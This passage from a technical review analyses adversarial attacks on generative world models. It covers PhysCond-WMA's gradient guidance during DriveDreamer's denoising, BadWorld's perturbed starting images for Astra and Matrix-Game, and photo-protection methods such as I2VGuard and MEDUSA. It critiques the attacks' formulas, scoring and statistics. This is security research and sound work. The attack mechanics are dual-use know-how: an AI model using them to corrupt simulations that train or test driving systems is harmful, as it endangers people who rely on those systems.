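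The threshold also decides when the attack begins to aim at its target. If the switch comes early, the latent is so noisy that SSCD, like the classifiers in AdvDiff, can hardly extract useful information from it, but by a later step the layout may already be fixed and there may be no room for a new car. Guo and colleagues' algorithm takes the switch step, Δ, as an input, but their list of settings doesn't give its value. *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks* (2025), which they cite, also uses a starting step Δ in its method for fooling chatbots that accept images.

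### One step in numbers

A real latent has a great many values, but a single one is enough to show what the gradient does. Take aₜ = 0.5, aₜ₋₁ = 0.6, a current value of 1, and a noise prediction of 0.4. In the deterministic sampler of Song and colleagues, the first line of the step estimates the clean value:

x̂₀ = (1 − √0.5 · 0.4) / √0.5 = 1.0142

The second line mixes noise back in:

xₜ₋₁ = √0.6 · 1.0142 + √0.4 · 0.4 = 1.0386

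Now suppose that the loss has a gradient of 0.5 at this point, which means that it rises when the value rises. The first stage adds 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05 to the noise prediction, making it 0.45. The estimate of the clean value falls to 0.9642, and the next state is

√0.6 · 0.9642 + √0.4 · 0.45 = 1.0315

The value has moved down by 0.0071. The loss rises with the value, so this change lowers the loss by about 0.5 · 0.0071 ≈ 0.0036. With a gradient of −0.5, the value would have moved up by the same amount and the loss would still have fallen.

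This doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. The noise prediction always has a negative factor in the one-line form of the sampler's step, because sₜ falls from step to step. In the example, its factor in the next state is −√aₜ₋₁ · (sₜ − sₜ₋₁) = −0.142. Anything an attacker adds to the noise prediction therefore moves the latent in the opposite direction, so adding a gradient moves the latent down that gradient. The same is true of the sampler of Ho and colleagues, which also subtracts the predicted noise.

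A change of 0.0071 is tiny, but the attack repeatedly makes such changes to all the values at once. If the gradient stayed at 0.5 from aₜ = 0.5 to the end and the disturbance did not affect the network's output, AdvAD's formula would give a total shift of 0.05 in the final latent. If the attack started at aₜ = 0.01, close to pure noise, the total would be ten times as large. In practice the disturbance does affect the network's output, so the total may be smaller or larger.

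The sign would be different in a flow-matching model. With the velocity defined as x₀ − e, the sampler adds the prediction to the latent, so adding a gradient to the prediction moves the latent up the gradient. Adapting the attack to GAIA-2 or HelloWorld would require reversing the sign and choosing new weights.

### The second stage: pulling towards the target

In the second stage, the attack uses a different noise prediction:

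ê″ = 0.9 · ê + 0.1 · [∇A − 0.6 · ∇L]

A is the similarity between the attacked latent and the target picture, and L is the discrepancy loss from the first stage. The expression in brackets rewards similarity to the target and penalizes departure from a normal video. The factor of 0.6 gives similarity to the target more weight than video quality. The attack repeats this until no denoising steps remain, and the decoder turns the final latent into frames.

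Guo and colleagues call this stage momentum-guided, and they say that it accumulates gradients along the denoising path. Momentum is a standard device in optimisation. Instead of following the latest gradient alone, one keeps a running average:

mₜ = 0.9 · mₜ₊₁ + 0.1 · gₜ

gₜ is the gradient at the current step and mₜ₊₁ is the average from the step before. A gradient from ten steps ago still contributes about a third as much as the current one, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The average smooths out changes in the gradient's direction between steps and strengthens any direction that persists. For a video, this could help keep an inserted object in place while the picture around it takes shape.

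### Checking the formulas against the description

The first term of the printed formula for the second stage is 0.9 times the model's current noise prediction, and nothing in the formula comes from an earlier step, so it isn't a running average. In *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks*, the momentum is a moving average of the noise, so Guo and colleagues may have meant the same and left out a symbol. Their claim that the gradients accumulate is true in a weaker sense, because each change to the latent carries over to the next step, but this is true of every guided sampler, including the one Dhariwal and Nichol described in 2021.

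Taken literally, the formula also leaves the latent after each step slightly noisier than the latents the network was trained on at that noise level. The sampler removes noise in proportion to the prediction, which the attack has scaled down by a tenth. The bracketed term doesn't make up for this, because a gradient is not an estimate of noise. In the worked example, the latent is about 2% too noisy if the original prediction was exact.

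The sign of the bracket is a more serious problem. ∇A − 0.6 · ∇L is the right direction in which to move the latent itself, since it leads to higher similarity and lower discrepancy. But the formula adds it to the noise prediction, and the sampler then moves the latent the opposite way. The numbers from the worked step show this. Suppose that the similarity has a gradient of 0.5, so that a higher value means a closer match with the target, and leave L aside:

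| Second-stage noise prediction | Value | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled by 0.9, no target gradient | 0.36 | 1.0443 |
| Target gradient added, as printed | 0.41 | 1.0372 |
| Target gradient subtracted | 0.31 | 1.0514 |

As printed, the step makes the latent less similar to the target than it would be without the gradient. A minus sign in front of the bracket would correct both terms inside it.

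Other readings of the formula avoid this problem but create new ones. If the sampler in the experiments used the opposite sign convention, the second stage would work, but the first would increase the discrepancy it is supposed to reduce. If A were a distance to the target instead of a similarity, adding its gradient would be correct, but the L term would still push the video away from a normal one. The algorithm also takes its gradients with respect to xₜ, the undisturbed latent, even for A, which depends only on the attacked latent x′ₜ. The most natural explanation is that Guo and colleagues used the two symbols loosely and meant x′ₜ in both stages, and the signs above assume this.

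The code they ran presumably used the correct mathematical sign, since otherwise the second stage would have worked against its own purpose. But their results can't confirm this, because the success criterion for the targeted attack measures how badly the video has gone wrong, not whether the target road sign or sedan appeared.

Other mistakes in the algorithm are easy to fix. It computes the second-stage noise prediction but then passes the sampler the first-stage one, so an exact implementation would never use the target. It sets a marker for the second stage when the loss passes the threshold, but the step number Δ actually starts that stage. Two programmers might fix this switch differently and get different videos. The second stage also loops over the remaining steps inside the main loop, which would then repeat them. No untargeted version of the algorithm has been published, so it is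 unclear how the second stage works without a target picture.

PhysCond-WMA requires the perturbation to be small, but its algorithm has no step that enforces this. It only multiplies its gradients by small weights, so a steep enough gradient could still produce a large change. AdvAD, by contrast, clips the change at every step, and MIRAGE clips its perturbation after every round.

### Does the attack change the map and boxes at all?

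PhysCond-WMA is named after DriveDreamer's physical conditions, the HD map and the 3D boxes, but both stages of the printed algorithm change only the noise prediction. Both stages also use gradients with respect to the latent. An attacker who wanted to perturb the map features would instead use gradients with respect to those features.

The two kinds of attack are related, because the noise prediction depends on the conditions. If c stands for the encoded map and boxes and δ for a small change to them, then

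ê(xₜ, t, c + δ) ≈ ê(xₜ, t, c) + J · δ

where J describes how strongly each value of the noise prediction responds to each value of the conditions. Every change to the conditions therefore changes the noise prediction. The reverse is not true. To reproduce the first stage through the conditions, an attacker would need a δ for which J · δ equals 0.1 · ∇L, and there may be none, since the network lets the map and boxes influence the picture only in certain ways. Somebody who writes to the noise prediction directly has no such limit.

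The algorithm computes a new gradient at each of the 25 denoising steps. But a map or a set of boxes normally stays the same for the whole run, so an attacker who altered a map file would have to find one change that worked at every step.

An attack through the conditions is possible in principle, since a white-box attacker can also compute gradients for the map and box features. The experiments may have worked this way, because Guo and colleagues report separate results for attacking only the map and only the boxes, and the printed algorithm provides no way to separate the two. They supply a ZIP file of attacked videos with the paper. The program that produced those videos would show what it changed, and with which sign.

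Until it is clear whether the attack changes the map and box features or the noise prediction, the safest description of PhysCond-WMA is guided sampling with a hostile goal. A gradient in the noise prediction moves the latent in a predictable direction, which is how classifier guidance has worked since 2021. The attack's mechanism determines what a developer should protect. Comparing the features in memory with a fresh encoding of the original files would reveal an attack on the features. If the attack changes the noise prediction instead, the features would match exactly, and the developer would have to check the sampling program.

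## The attack on DriveDreamer: results and how far they can be trusted

One sign in the printed formulas of PhysCond-WMA appears to be wrong, so the evidence that the attack works comes from the videos it produced. Guo and colleagues attacked two driving diffusion models using scenes from nuScenes. They trained DriveDreamer themselves, following its developers' recipe, and used the released weights for DriveDreamer-2. Each experiment produced 100 clips, each showing six camera views of 448 by 256 pixels.

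### Success rates and video quality

No standard measure of success existed for attacks on world models, so Guo and colleagues made their own. A rater scores each clip on three scales, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The semantic score measures whether vehicles, people, lights and lane markings are recognisable. The logical score measures whether things move continuously and stay in physically possible places. The decision score measures whether the car carrying the cameras responds properly to risks, such as a pedestrian or a red light. An attack counts as successful if the three scores average above 0.5. Twenty volunteers with driving experience scored the clips, and so did GPT-5, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images.

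| Model | Attack | FID | FVD | Success rate (humans) | Success rate (GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDreamer | none | 52.6 | 452.0 | – | – |
| DriveDreamer | untargeted | 54.9 | 481.6 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| DriveDreamer | targeted | 54.1 | 474.3 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | none | 18.4 | 74.9 | – | – |
| DriveDreamer-2 | untargeted | 21.6 | 77.3 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | targeted | 20.5 | 75.7 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

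FID rose by about 9% and FVD by 3.9% on average, but the increases varied considerably. The targeted attack raised DriveDreamer's FID by 3%, while the untargeted attack raised DriveDreamer-2's by 17%.

The volunteers and GPT-5 ranked the four attacks in the same order, but the volunteers found about twice as many successes. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-5, which they think judges how single frames look and misses changes that build up over time. In their example, an oncoming bus turns into a truck, although every frame looks normal. The volunteers counted the clip as a success, but GPT-5 did not. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so a current model might catch more.

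Guo and colleagues also explain why ten of the attacked clips count as successes. In three, something moves at the wrong speed during a wait at a red light. Three have missing or unclear road markings, and two have a vehicle of the wrong type, including the bus. In the last two, the car itself drives badly, failing to slow down at an intersection in one and changing lanes without slowing in the other. These faults differ a lot in importance. A planner should treat a bus and a truck much alike, but a missing pedestrian crossing could matter a lot.

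None of the ten explanations mentions a new object from a target picture, and the scores don't measure whether one is present, so how often the intended object appeared is unknown.

### What a score above 0.5 requires

The detailed scoring rules fit the bus example badly. On the semantic scale, 0 means the important things are always recognisable, 0.6 means frequent blur that often hinders understanding, and 0.8 means the important things are hard to recognise most of the time. A sharp picture of a truck is easy to recognise, so it should score 0 even if the truck was a bus a second earlier. The change from bus to truck counts as a fault on the logical scale, and only for the cameras that show it.

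But raters average each scale over all six cameras. When a clip contains no obvious risk, the decision score is 0.2 by default, so the semantic and logical averages have to add up to more than 1.3 out of a possible 2. Suppose one camera gets the worst mark on all three scales, while the other five look perfect and show no risk. The clip then scores

(0.17 + 0.17 + 0.33) / 3 = 0.22

Such a clip would pass 0.5 only if three of its six cameras got the worst mark on everything. By these rules GPT-5 was probably right about the bus, and the volunteers judged more loosely. Guo and colleagues had shown the volunteers definitions and examples of successful attacks before they started, so the volunteers may have looked for changes of that kind and marked a clip as a success when they found one.

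The rules also give reason to doubt the claim that the attack is hard to notice. A clip without a risky situation passes 0.5 only if most of its views are badly blurred or show impossible motion, which is easy to notice. A clip in which the car drives through a red light can pass while looking fairly normal, because if the decision score is 1 in every view, the other two averages need to add up to only a little over 0.5. Separate averages for the three scales would show which kind of damage the raters found, but the published results give only the overall success rate.

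Even if the scoring were perfect, the attack would count as a success only when an attentive person noticed a fault. A false scene that fooled all the raters would therefore count as a failure, although it's what an attacker would most want.

### Would the raters have failed a clean video?

Guo and colleagues give no success rate for unattacked videos. If a fifth of DriveDreamer's ordinary clips also scored above 0.5, the untargeted attack's success rate of 0.25 would be little evidence that the attack works. Such a baseline is plausible for a model with an FVD of 452.

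Newer models make mistakes of this kind too. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes how a model trained mostly on routine driving can produce realistic video while "systematically replacing impending collisions with benign outcomes". In such a clip, a car might slow down or drift aside for no physical reason. A rater checking for logical motion could well give the clip a low score even though no one had attacked the model.

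Guo and colleagues ran a relevant experiment for another purpose. They switched off one stage of the attack on DriveDreamer-2 at a time, letting the model denoise normally for the remaining steps, and had volunteers rate the results. In a separate test, they attacked only the map or only the boxes.

| Version of the attack | Untargeted: FVD | Untargeted: success | Targeted: FVD | Targeted: success |
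|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 85.4 | 0.04 | 85.1 | 0.03 |
| Second stage only | 96.9 | 0.06 | 105.0 | 0.11 |
| Map only | 76.9 | 0.21 | 77.1 | 0.40 |
| Boxes only | 78.1 | 0.25 | 76.4 | 0.39 |
| Full attack | 77.3 | 0.32 | 75.7 | 0.55 |

The first stage inserts nothing by itself, so the clips made with it alone are the closest thing to a clean control. The volunteers failed 7 of these 200 clips. If they had been failing clips for poor general quality, they should have failed many more, because these clips have a worse FVD than those from the full attack. The clips made with the second stage alone had an even worse FVD, 105, yet only 11% of them counted as successful attacks. The volunteers were evidently responding to something in the full attack that FVD doesn't measure.

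This is the best evidence in the paper. It makes a high false-alarm rate on DriveDreamer-2 unlikely, if the same volunteers scored all the versions by the same standard without knowing which was which. Guo and colleagues don't describe any blinding. They ran no such test on DriveDreamer, whose ordinary videos are much worse, so the 0.25 and 0.41 are harder to interpret.

In the same table, following the first stage with ordinary denoising led to an FVD of about 85, but continuing with the attack unexpectedly led to a better score of 77 or less. The second stage may repair damage from the first, although there is no obvious reason in its formula why it should. Alternatively, FVD may vary by several points from one set of 100 clips to another. If so, the rise from 74.9 to 75.7 under the targeted attack and the difference between the map and box results are too small to mean anything.

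### Chance, and the number of raters

With 100 clips, a success rate of 0.55 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.65. The gap between the full attack and either single stage is much too wide for chance to explain. Chance also doesn't explain the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks on either model.

The evidence for other comparisons is weaker. Attacking the map alone and attacking the boxes alone worked about equally well, at 0.40 and 0.39. Attacking both did better, at 0.55, but the interval for that difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.29, and in the untargeted case the interval includes zero. Guo and colleagues explain that the map fixes the layout of the road while the boxes fix the objects, so attacking the map produces a wrong road sign and attacking the boxes produces an odd-looking vehicle. The explanation for the vehicle makes sense, but the map layers contain no road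 signs, so it isn't obvious why disturbing them would produce a wrong one.

Guo and colleagues chose the loss threshold of 0.15 by comparing success rates and FVD on DriveDreamer-2. If they used the same clips to choose the threshold and to report results, the success rate of 0.55 is the best of several tries and slightly overstates how well the attack works.

The interval also ignores disagreement between raters, for which no figures exist. The description of the rating is hard to reconcile with the number of clips. Twenty people who each scored 20 videos would produce 400 ratings, enough for 200 clips at two ratings each. But the main results alone involve 400 attacked clips, and the tests of single stages and single conditions add 800 more. The simplest explanation is that each person scored 20 videos per experiment. Every clip would then have four ratings, consistent with the statement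 that each had "at least two".

Guo and colleagues argue that stronger generators are more vulnerable, because the volunteers' success rate was 28% higher on DriveDreamer-2 than on DriveDreamer for untargeted attacks and 34% higher for targeted ones. The absolute differences are 0.07 and 0.14. Chance could easily produce the first and could conceivably produce the second. The models also differ in much more than strength. One was developed from an image generator and the other from a video generator, they take in the boxes differently, and one is a retrained copy. Comparing only two models can't establish which difference matters. The reasoning behind the claim is plausible, since a model that follows its conditions closely and keeps objects consistent might also carry a disturbance faithfully from frame to frame. Testing it would require training one generator at several sizes.

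### The scores for clean video

The claim that the attack preserves quality depends on the clean scores, which Guo and colleagues probably took from an earlier publication. They trained their own DriveDreamer, but its reported FID of 52.6 and FVD of 452.0 are the same as the scores that the model's developers had published for video generated from driving actions, and a retrained model is unlikely to match both exactly. (DriveDreamer has much lower scores in the comparison with its successor, probably because there it received the true future maps and boxes instead of predicting them.) Guo and colleagues may therefore be comparing attacked clips from one copy of the model with clean clips from another.

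For DriveDreamer-2, the clean FID of 18.4 and FVD of 74.9 also match the published scores, in this case those for video generated from the front camera's footage. This match is less surprising because the attack used the released weights. But Guo and colleagues say that they used an image as the condition. If they gave the model the first frame from all six cameras, the correct published scores for comparison would be 11.2 and 55.7, and the targeted attack would have raised FID by 83% and FVD by 36%. The attacked scores are so close to 18.4 and 74.9 that the front-camera setting seems more likely. Even so, FID depends on the number of images used to compute it and tends to come out too high with small samples. Generating the same 100 clips without the attack, from the same starting noise, would have avoided these doubts.

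### Training a detector on attacked frames

To test whether attacked video harms other software, Guo and colleagues added 800 frames from 100 attacked clips to the training data of FCOS3D, which detects objects in three dimensions from camera images. They report two scores, and higher is better for both. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines mAP with the errors in the detector's estimates of each object's position, size, heading and speed.

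| Generated training data | DriveDreamer: mAP | DriveDreamer: NDS | DriveDreamer-2: mAP | DriveDreamer-2: NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 38.1 | – | – |
| Clean | 30.9 | 38.3 | 31.7 | 43.5 |
| Attacked | 29.8 | 37.6 | 30.4 | 41.6 |

Relative to clean generated video, the attacks lowered the detector's mAP by 1.1 and 1.3 points, or about 4%. A developer may care more about the comparison with using no generated video at all. Against that baseline, the attacked DriveDreamer frames caused a small loss of 0.4 points. The other 0.7 points of the 1.1-point drop are the improvement that clean generated video would have provided.

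The 0.4-point difference may also be noise. Detectors trained on the same data with different random seeds seldom get identical scores, and nothing indicates that Guo and colleagues trained any of theirs more than once, so the difference is weak evidence. The small amount of data is another reason for caution. The nuScenes training scenes are labelled twice a second, giving about 28,000 labelled moments, and 800 frames is less than 3% of that. Mislabeled data can have outsized effects, but the experiment should be repeated when so few frames appear to cause a change of this size.

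The DriveDreamer-2 column may mix results from two detectors. Its scores for clean generated video, 31.7 mAP and 43.5 NDS, are exactly those DriveDreamer-2 reports for a different detector, StreamPETR, trained on real footage alone. With generated video added, StreamPETR's mAP rose to 32.6 or 32.9, depending on the setting. The FCOS3D figures also suggest a mix-up. Switching generators supposedly raised mAP by only 0.8 points but NDS by 5.2, which a change of detector would explain better than 800 better-looking frames. The match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the row labelled as clean generated data shows a result obtained without any, and the 1.3-point drop compares two different detectors unless the attacked result also comes from StreamPETR.

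The experiment also lacks a control for poor video quality, which might harm a detector whether or not an attacker caused it. Training a detector on the clips from the first stage alone, which have a worse FVD but few visible changes of content, would have shown whether the false content causes the harm.

### Planning

The last test concerns the path a car plans for the next three seconds. Under the attack, the average distance between the planned and recorded paths rose from 0.29 to 0.33 metres, and the collision rate from 0.15% to 0.19%. These are relative increases of 13.8% and 26.7%. Guo and colleagues say planning got worse by "about 20%", which is evidently the average of the two.

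The planned path moved by four centimetres in absolute terms. The attacked version still followed the recorded paths more closely than VAD, a dedicated planner listed for comparison, which was off by 0.37 metres. The collision figures rest on very few events. The validation set has about 6,000 labelled moments, so 0.15% is around nine collisions and 0.19% around eleven.

It isn't quite clear which system did this planning. The two rows are labelled with the names of DriveDreamer and the attack, and neither mentions a separate planner. DriveDreamer predicts the car's future actions along with the video, so the attack probably disturbed DriveDreamer's own predictions. These are based partly on features inside the denoising network, which would explain how the attack could affect them. They don't depend heavily on those features, though, since the error in predicted speed rose only from 0.14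 to 0.15 metres per second when the developers left them out. If the planning was DriveDreamer's own, the test doesn't show that attacked video would mislead another company's planner.

The test was also open-loop. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) separates how direct the evidence is from the level at which the outcome was measured, and asks for measurements that connect a model's behaviour to closed-loop safety. Guo and colleagues' ratings are fairly direct evidence about what the generator produces. But without a closed-loop result, we can only guess how much an attack would distort a simulation that runs for minutes.

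One finding still looks solid despite these doubts. On DriveDreamer-2, people judged clips from the full attack faulty far more often than clips from either stage alone, and the full attack also had a lower FVD. A disturbance during denoising can therefore change what a driving video shows without making its FVD, the usual measure of quality, much worse. It remains unclear whether an attacker can choose the change, and the harm to detectors and planners is small and uncertain.

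### Later work, and newer driving models

As of early December 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated the experiment, though later papers mention it. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) describes it as an attack on map and box channels whose results stay visually plausible, but does not test it.

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by an overlapping team, describes a program that searches for the best way to attack agents that play Atari games or control simulated bodies. An attack with the same name, PhysCond-WMA, is one of the five the program can choose from. It caused the largest loss of reward in 15 of the 26 Atari games, but it was slow. On a combined score that also penalises running time, it came first in only 4 of the Atari games and 2 of the 20 control tasks. This can't count as a replication of the attack on DriveDreamer, because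 the targets were mostly small models that predict compressed states, not diffusion models that generate video. The method also differed: the attacker changed the images that the agent saw, within a fixed limit per pixel, and had no map, boxes or denoising to interfere with.

Better outside evidence comes from people who weren't trying to attack anything. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, wanted to find dangerous but realistic futures for testing. They worked with Vista, a diffusion model that generates 25 frames from a car's front camera. They left the denoising steps alone and adjusted the starting noise. After each video, a vision-language model judged whether an event described in words had taken place, and the search followed the gradient of

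log p(yes) − log p(no)

for 20 rounds. A second term kept the noise looking like ordinary noise. Vista starts from 921,600 random values, and the length of such a vector is almost always close to √921,600 = 960, so the search paid a penalty for moving away from that length. On 300 driving scenes, 200 of them just before a collision, the steered videos matched the described event better than the best of a batch of random videos that used the same computing budget. A separate model did the judging, which guards against a search that merely fools its own scorer.

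So Seo and colleagues, working with a different driving model, Vista, have used gradients to steer a generator towards chosen events, which is what Guo and colleagues' targeted attack was meant to do. However, they could not make the original Vista produce collisions, which it had not trained on, until they trained it further on footage that included crashes. An attacker who controls only the starting noise may likewise be limited to events the model could already generate, which easily include a red light or an extra car.

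Adding gradients during denoising, as PhysCond-WMA does, may get past this limit. Seo and colleagues also tried this, using classifier guidance in a toy world where a car moves at constant speed and its steering sometimes reverses at random. They knew the rules of this world, so they could work out which of 5,000 test drives could end in the danger zone. The guidance often produced failures on drives where none was possible. They count this as a defect for testing a car, but it would be useful to an attacker as long as the images still looked normal. The toy model had only 1,024 noise values and predicted one small image at a time, so this result is at most a hint about driving video.

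Recent attacks on world models use other methods. Shen and colleagues perturb the starting image of general interactive models, and *BadDreamer* (2026) covers poisoned training data for driving models. *HelloWorld* still takes maps and boxes as conditions, so it would be a good model for repeating Guo and colleagues' experiment, with clean clips mixed among the attacked ones and raters who don't know which are which.

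## Attacks through the starting image

The attack by Guo and colleagues required access to DriveDreamer while it was running. An attacker who supplies only the starting image, such as the owner of a dashcam, has to make all changes to it before generation begins. In June 2026, Shen and colleagues showed that such changes can ruin the resulting video. They tested their attack, BadWorld, on two general interactive world models, Astra and Matrix-Game 2.0, but not on a driving simulator.

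*Astra* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that a user steers by moving a virtual camera. It generates video in chunks of 8 latent frames, and Shen and colleagues ran it with 50 denoising steps per chunk. Zhu and colleagues trained it partly on nuScenes, but only 850 of the roughly 397,000 training clips showed driving. The BadWorld tests started from the first frames of 100 landscape videos and used none of the driving clips.

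*Matrix-game 2.0* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster model that responds to keyboard and mouse input at 25 frames per second, using only three denoising steps per chunk. Its training data included 574 hours of driving in a video game. In the BadWorld experiment closest to driving, Shen and colleagues attacked this model with 100 frames from *Grand Theft Auto*, after using an image editor to turn the vehicles into black sedans like those in the training footage.

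### Attacking a video that doesn't exist yet

In BadWorld, the attacker has no correct future video to push the model's output away from, and doesn't know which way the user will steer. Ideally, Shen and colleagues would have maximised the difference between the videos generated from the altered and original images, but that requires gradients through every denoising step of every chunk, which takes too much computation.

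BadWorld instead attacks a single prediction of the velocity, the direction from noise to data in a flow-matching model. To make this prediction, the network normally needs a noisy version of the future chunk and the chunks before it. The attacker has neither, so Shen and colleagues found a substitute for each.

The attack replaces the noisy chunk with pure noise. This is nearly correct because the attack uses only the start of denoising, the noisiest 5% of the schedule, where the clean video contributes at most a twentieth of the latent. For the earlier chunks, the attack repeats the altered starting image as if nothing had moved. Using real generated history instead, refreshed every 50 updates, made almost no difference.

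The attack can now compute how the predicted velocity depends on each pixel of the image. It updates the perturbation δ by projected gradient descent:

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L))

L is the loss the attacker wants to reduce, and α is the step size, which is 0.005 for Astra. Clipping keeps every pixel's change within 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 levels on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. BadWorld updates each image 300 times, with new noise and a new camera path each time.

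### Four ways to spoil the velocity

Shen and colleagues compared four goals. The first two concern the length of the predicted velocity v̂: make ‖v̂‖² as small as possible, or as large as possible. The other two concern its direction. They define a reference velocity

v_ref = x_img − e

where x_img is the encoded original image and e is the noise. Following v_ref would produce a video in which the first frame never changes. Making ‖v̂ − v_ref‖² small should therefore freeze the scene, and making it large should cause the content to drift.

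The smallest velocity did the most damage overall, and the sampler's arithmetic shows why. Suppose that every velocity kept its proper direction, x₀ − e, but shrank to a fraction s of its proper length. The sampler would then finish at

e + s · (x₀ − e) = s · x₀ + (1 − s) · e

With s = 0.7, the final latent would still contain 30% of the starting noise. Shen and colleagues checked this by scaling the velocity directly, without an attack. When the velocity was too small, the sampler stopped short of a clean video and the pictures were grey, blurred and disordered. Too large a velocity made the sampler overshoot, which produced harsh contrast and saturated colours but left the scene more coherent.

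This explanation is incomplete, because BadWorld computes its perturbation only for the noisiest 5% of the schedule, and even a velocity of zero there would leave only about 5% extra noise. The altered image remains an input to the model during the later steps, so it probably weakens those predictions too. Later steps may also build on a layout that the early steps got wrong.

### How the damage can grow

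After generating a noisy chunk, the model has to continue from noisy frames. He et al. saw the same problem in Matrix-Game without an attacker. When they increased the model's context from 6 latent frames to 9, visual faults appeared sooner. They think the model relied too heavily on its stored frames and came to treat early faults as part of the scene.

*TriTD* (2026), a paper on faster video generation, gives a formula for the worst case. In its upper bound on the total error of a video with C chunks, an error introduced in chunk c has the weight

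w_c = (1 − L^(C−c+1)) / (1 − L)

where L (here a constant, not the attacker's loss) limits how strongly a change in the context can change the next chunk. Shen and colleagues' Matrix-Game videos had 20 chunks. With L = 0.9, an error in the first chunk would count about 9 times as much as one in the last, and with L = 1.1 about 57 times as much. Since this is only an upper bound, the real error may grow far less or fade.

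The decline can also be sudden. In *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026), a video collapsed at the same frame where the network's internal features lost most of their variety. Checking only the first few chunks could therefore miss a later collapse. Shen and colleagues scored whole videos, not successive chunks, so their tables don't show how quickly the damage grew.

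### Searching for the camera paths that resist

A perturbation computed for a camera moving forward might fail when the user turns left. Shen and colleagues treat this as a contest between the perturbation and the path:

min over δ, max over c, of F(c, δ)

F is the expected loss when the camera follows path c. The attacker wants F to be low, so the current perturbation δ is least effective on the path with the highest F. The attack searches for such paths, then updates δ to lower the loss on them.

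On Astra, each frame of a path has three numbers, for turning, moving forward and shifting sideways, so an eight-frame chunk has 24. Gradients with respect to the path are impractical to compute, so the search uses CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), which needs only scores. It draws a batch of random paths, ranks them by F, and shifts the centre of its distribution towards the best ones. It also learns which changes work well together, such as a steady turn with forward motion, and draws more paths that combine them. Limits on each movement, and on how fast it may change, rule out jerky paths that would not have appeared in the model's training data.

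### Results

Shen and colleagues generated three videos per model from each of 100 images. The table gives two of their measures. Imaging quality is higher when a video has less visible distortion, such as noise and blur. MEt3R reconstructs the 3D geometry of pairs of frames and measures how much they disagree, so a higher score is worse.

| Starting image | Astra: imaging quality | Astra: MEt3R | Matrix-Game: imaging quality | Matrix-Game: MEt3R |
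|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.690 | 0.151 | 0.648 | 0.098 |
| Random noise | 0.680 | 0.150 | 0.647 | 0.101 |
| Largest velocity | 0.657 | 0.154 | 0.491 | 0.119 |
| Smallest velocity | 0.513 | 0.264 | 0.442 | 0.204 |
| Largest drift | 0.564 | 0.207 | 0.364 | 0.159 |
| Smallest drift | 0.601 | 0.166 | 0.623 | 0.101 |
| Smallest velocity with path search | 0.524 | 0.265 | – | – |

Random noise with the same mean and variance as the attack's perturbation had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the perturbation's computed pattern rather than its size. Zhu and colleagues had trained Astra with noisy past frames to keep it responsive to the user's commands. That may have helped against random noise, but it evidently didn't protect the model from BadWorld.

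Matrix-Game was vulnerable to more of the objectives, and the largest drift lowered its imaging quality even further than the smallest velocity did. This may be partly because it uses only three denoising steps. Its first step covers much more of the way from noise to video than the first of Astra's 50, which leaves fewer chances to correct a bad start.

A larger perturbation would not have made the attack much stronger. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered Astra's imaging quality only from 0.513 to 0.507, while a limit of 0.03 was enough to lower it to 0.563.

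When Shen and colleagues drew noise levels from the whole schedule instead of the noisiest 5%, the attack failed. Imaging quality was 0.715, slightly better than for unaltered images, and MEt3R was 0.167. They conclude that an attacker has to target the early steps, which fits the evidence that these steps set the layout. But the test may exaggerate how much targeting the early steps matters. In the published formula, the network receives pure noise at every noise level. If the comparison did the same, at the later levels the network received pure noise labelled as a nearly finished video, and the gradients would have been of little use even if late steps were vulnerable.

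The path search added very little on average. Shen and colleagues then tried it on the 10 images that had best resisted the plain attack, with seven camera paths each. MEt3R rose from 0.249 to 0.256 and imaging quality stayed at 0.556. Even this small gain is doubtful, because the plain attack had done badly on these images and repeating it with different random numbers might also have improved the results. Preparing the attack on random camera paths nearly made up for not knowing the user's future commands, at least for the gentle camera movements in these tests.

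### The same technique as protection for photographs

Most work on perturbing a starting image aims to protect photographs from misuse. Anyone can use an image-to-video model to animate a stranger's photograph, but if the owner adds a suitable perturbation before posting it, the fake video should come out spoiled. Shen and colleagues suggest this use for BadWorld too.

*I2VGuard* (Gui, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines three attacks on image-to-video models. The first pushes the encoded image towards a low-quality target. The second disrupts temporal attention, which lets frames exchange information, so that motion becomes incoherent. The third pushes the denoised result away from the video that the original photograph would have produced. With changes limited to 0.03 per pixel, the combined attack lowered the image quality of Stable Video Diffusion, a widely used model, from 67.3 to 64.4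 on a scale of 100, and its subject consistency from 95.9 to 91.6. These average effects are modest, since both scores varied by several points from video to video. The attack on the encoder contributed most. Without it, subject consistency was 94.7, about the same as with random noise (94.9).

Some of the protected photographs produced videos that barely moved. In one, a woman who should have dropped a cup stayed almost still. Gui and colleagues excluded near-static videos from their averages, because a frozen picture is perfectly smooth and consistent and would have scored as a success for the video model.

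*MEDUSA* (Yu, Zha et al., 2026) describes an attack that freezes the video by manipulating the temporal attention matrix, in which row i gives the share of information that frame i takes from each frame, including itself. In a normal video, each frame draws mostly on itself and its neighbours, so the rows differ. If the matrix has rank 1, all its rows must be identical, because each row adds up to 1. Every frame then receives the same mixture, and the model repeats nearly the same picture.

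Rank is a whole number and gives no useful gradient, so MEDUSA minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. For 25 frames, this sum is 25 when each frame attends only to itself and 1 when every frame attends equally to all frames. Yu and colleagues also tried to force the attention directly into a fixed pattern, but the gradients vanished. They report that MEDUSA suppresses motion more completely than earlier methods, which often leave some movement or shift the colours.

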